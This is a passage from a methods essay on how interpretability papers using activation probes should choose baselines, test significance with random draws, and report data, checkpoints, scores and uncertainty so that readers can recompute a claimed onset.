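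Outsiders can't probe a closed model's activations, but they can still check a published score against the text if the developer releases the prompts, labels and splits. Garg needed only these to compute floors for the four earlier studies. Only the developer can run the comparison with an untrained model. Researchers can repeat the experiment on an open model of similar design, but the result is then about that model.

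The Monte Carlo test takes fairly little compute, since 20 random draws are enough. Reblitz-Richardson ran the main experiments on 57 early and mid-training checkpoints, 20 of them from a 7-billion-parameter model, in about six hours on a laptop. At that average time per checkpoint, 20 random draws would add about two hours. If a model is so large that only five draws are feasible, $p$ can't fall below 0.17, and the paper should report the five scores and the gap without claiming significance.

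Text classifiers take almost no compute, so there is little reason to leave them out or report a weak one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tried several combinations of word statistics and classifiers and used the best as its baseline. The probe still did much better on the evaluation datasets, which is more convincing than if it had beaten only the first classifier tried.

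### What a paper should report

Belinkov doesn't ask every study to run every control, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework. But a paper that gives an onset should include enough for a reader to recompute it under a different criterion:

- **Claim and baselines.** The paper should state both, and say whether the researchers chose them before seeing the probe scores. If several floors are defensible, Garg recommends reporting a nested series, which could start with text length, then add word counts, then averaged token vectors.
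- **Data.** This means the prompts, the labels, the training and test splits, and which prompts form pairs.
- **Checkpoints.** Each needs its step number and token count, including the checkpoints that failed the criterion.
- **Activations.** The paper should give the layer, the token position or averaging method, and how the researchers chose them. If they picked the best layer, readers need the scores for the others too.
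- **Probe.** Readers need its type, its settings, the number of labels and any tuning, for trained and untrained models alike.
- **Scores.** A mean and standard deviation aren't enough for the random draws, because the Monte Carlo test needs each draw's score. The text classifier's score belongs in the same table.
- **Onset criterion.** This includes whether the score has to stay above the threshold at all later checkpoints.

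Every probe score should be reported with the size of its test set. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that probes for six kinds of moral concern all reach 100% accuracy on OLMo 2 1B, but the test sets have only 8 to 16 examples each. The paper notes that the 95% confidence interval for 16 correct answers out of 16 has a lower bound of about 0.79. For 8 out of 8, the lower bound is 0.63. A perfect score rules out accuracies below 0.95 only if the test set has at least 72 examples.

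Baselines are estimates too, and their uncertainty can change a conclusion. In Braun's study of benchmark contamination, one result had a $p$-value of 0.0075 when the analysis treated the correction for surface differences as exact, and 0.0745 when it included the correction's variance. In Braun's simulations, resampling the test items without refitting the probe gave false alarms up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for a test that refitted it. Reporting scores from several training splits would show readers how much the fitted probe varies.

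The simplest way to estimate the uncertainty in an onset is to resample the test prompts many times, score the probe and the text classifier on each sample, and record the onset each time. In the invented study, under the same assumptions as for the standard error, the onset measured against word counts would fall at step 2,000 in about 31% of samples, at step 10,000 in 67% and at step 100,000 in 2%. To repeat this with another criterion, a reader needs only a file of the scores that each checkpoint, random draw and text classifier gave each test prompt. For the sales conversations, that file would have 400 rows and 25 columns.
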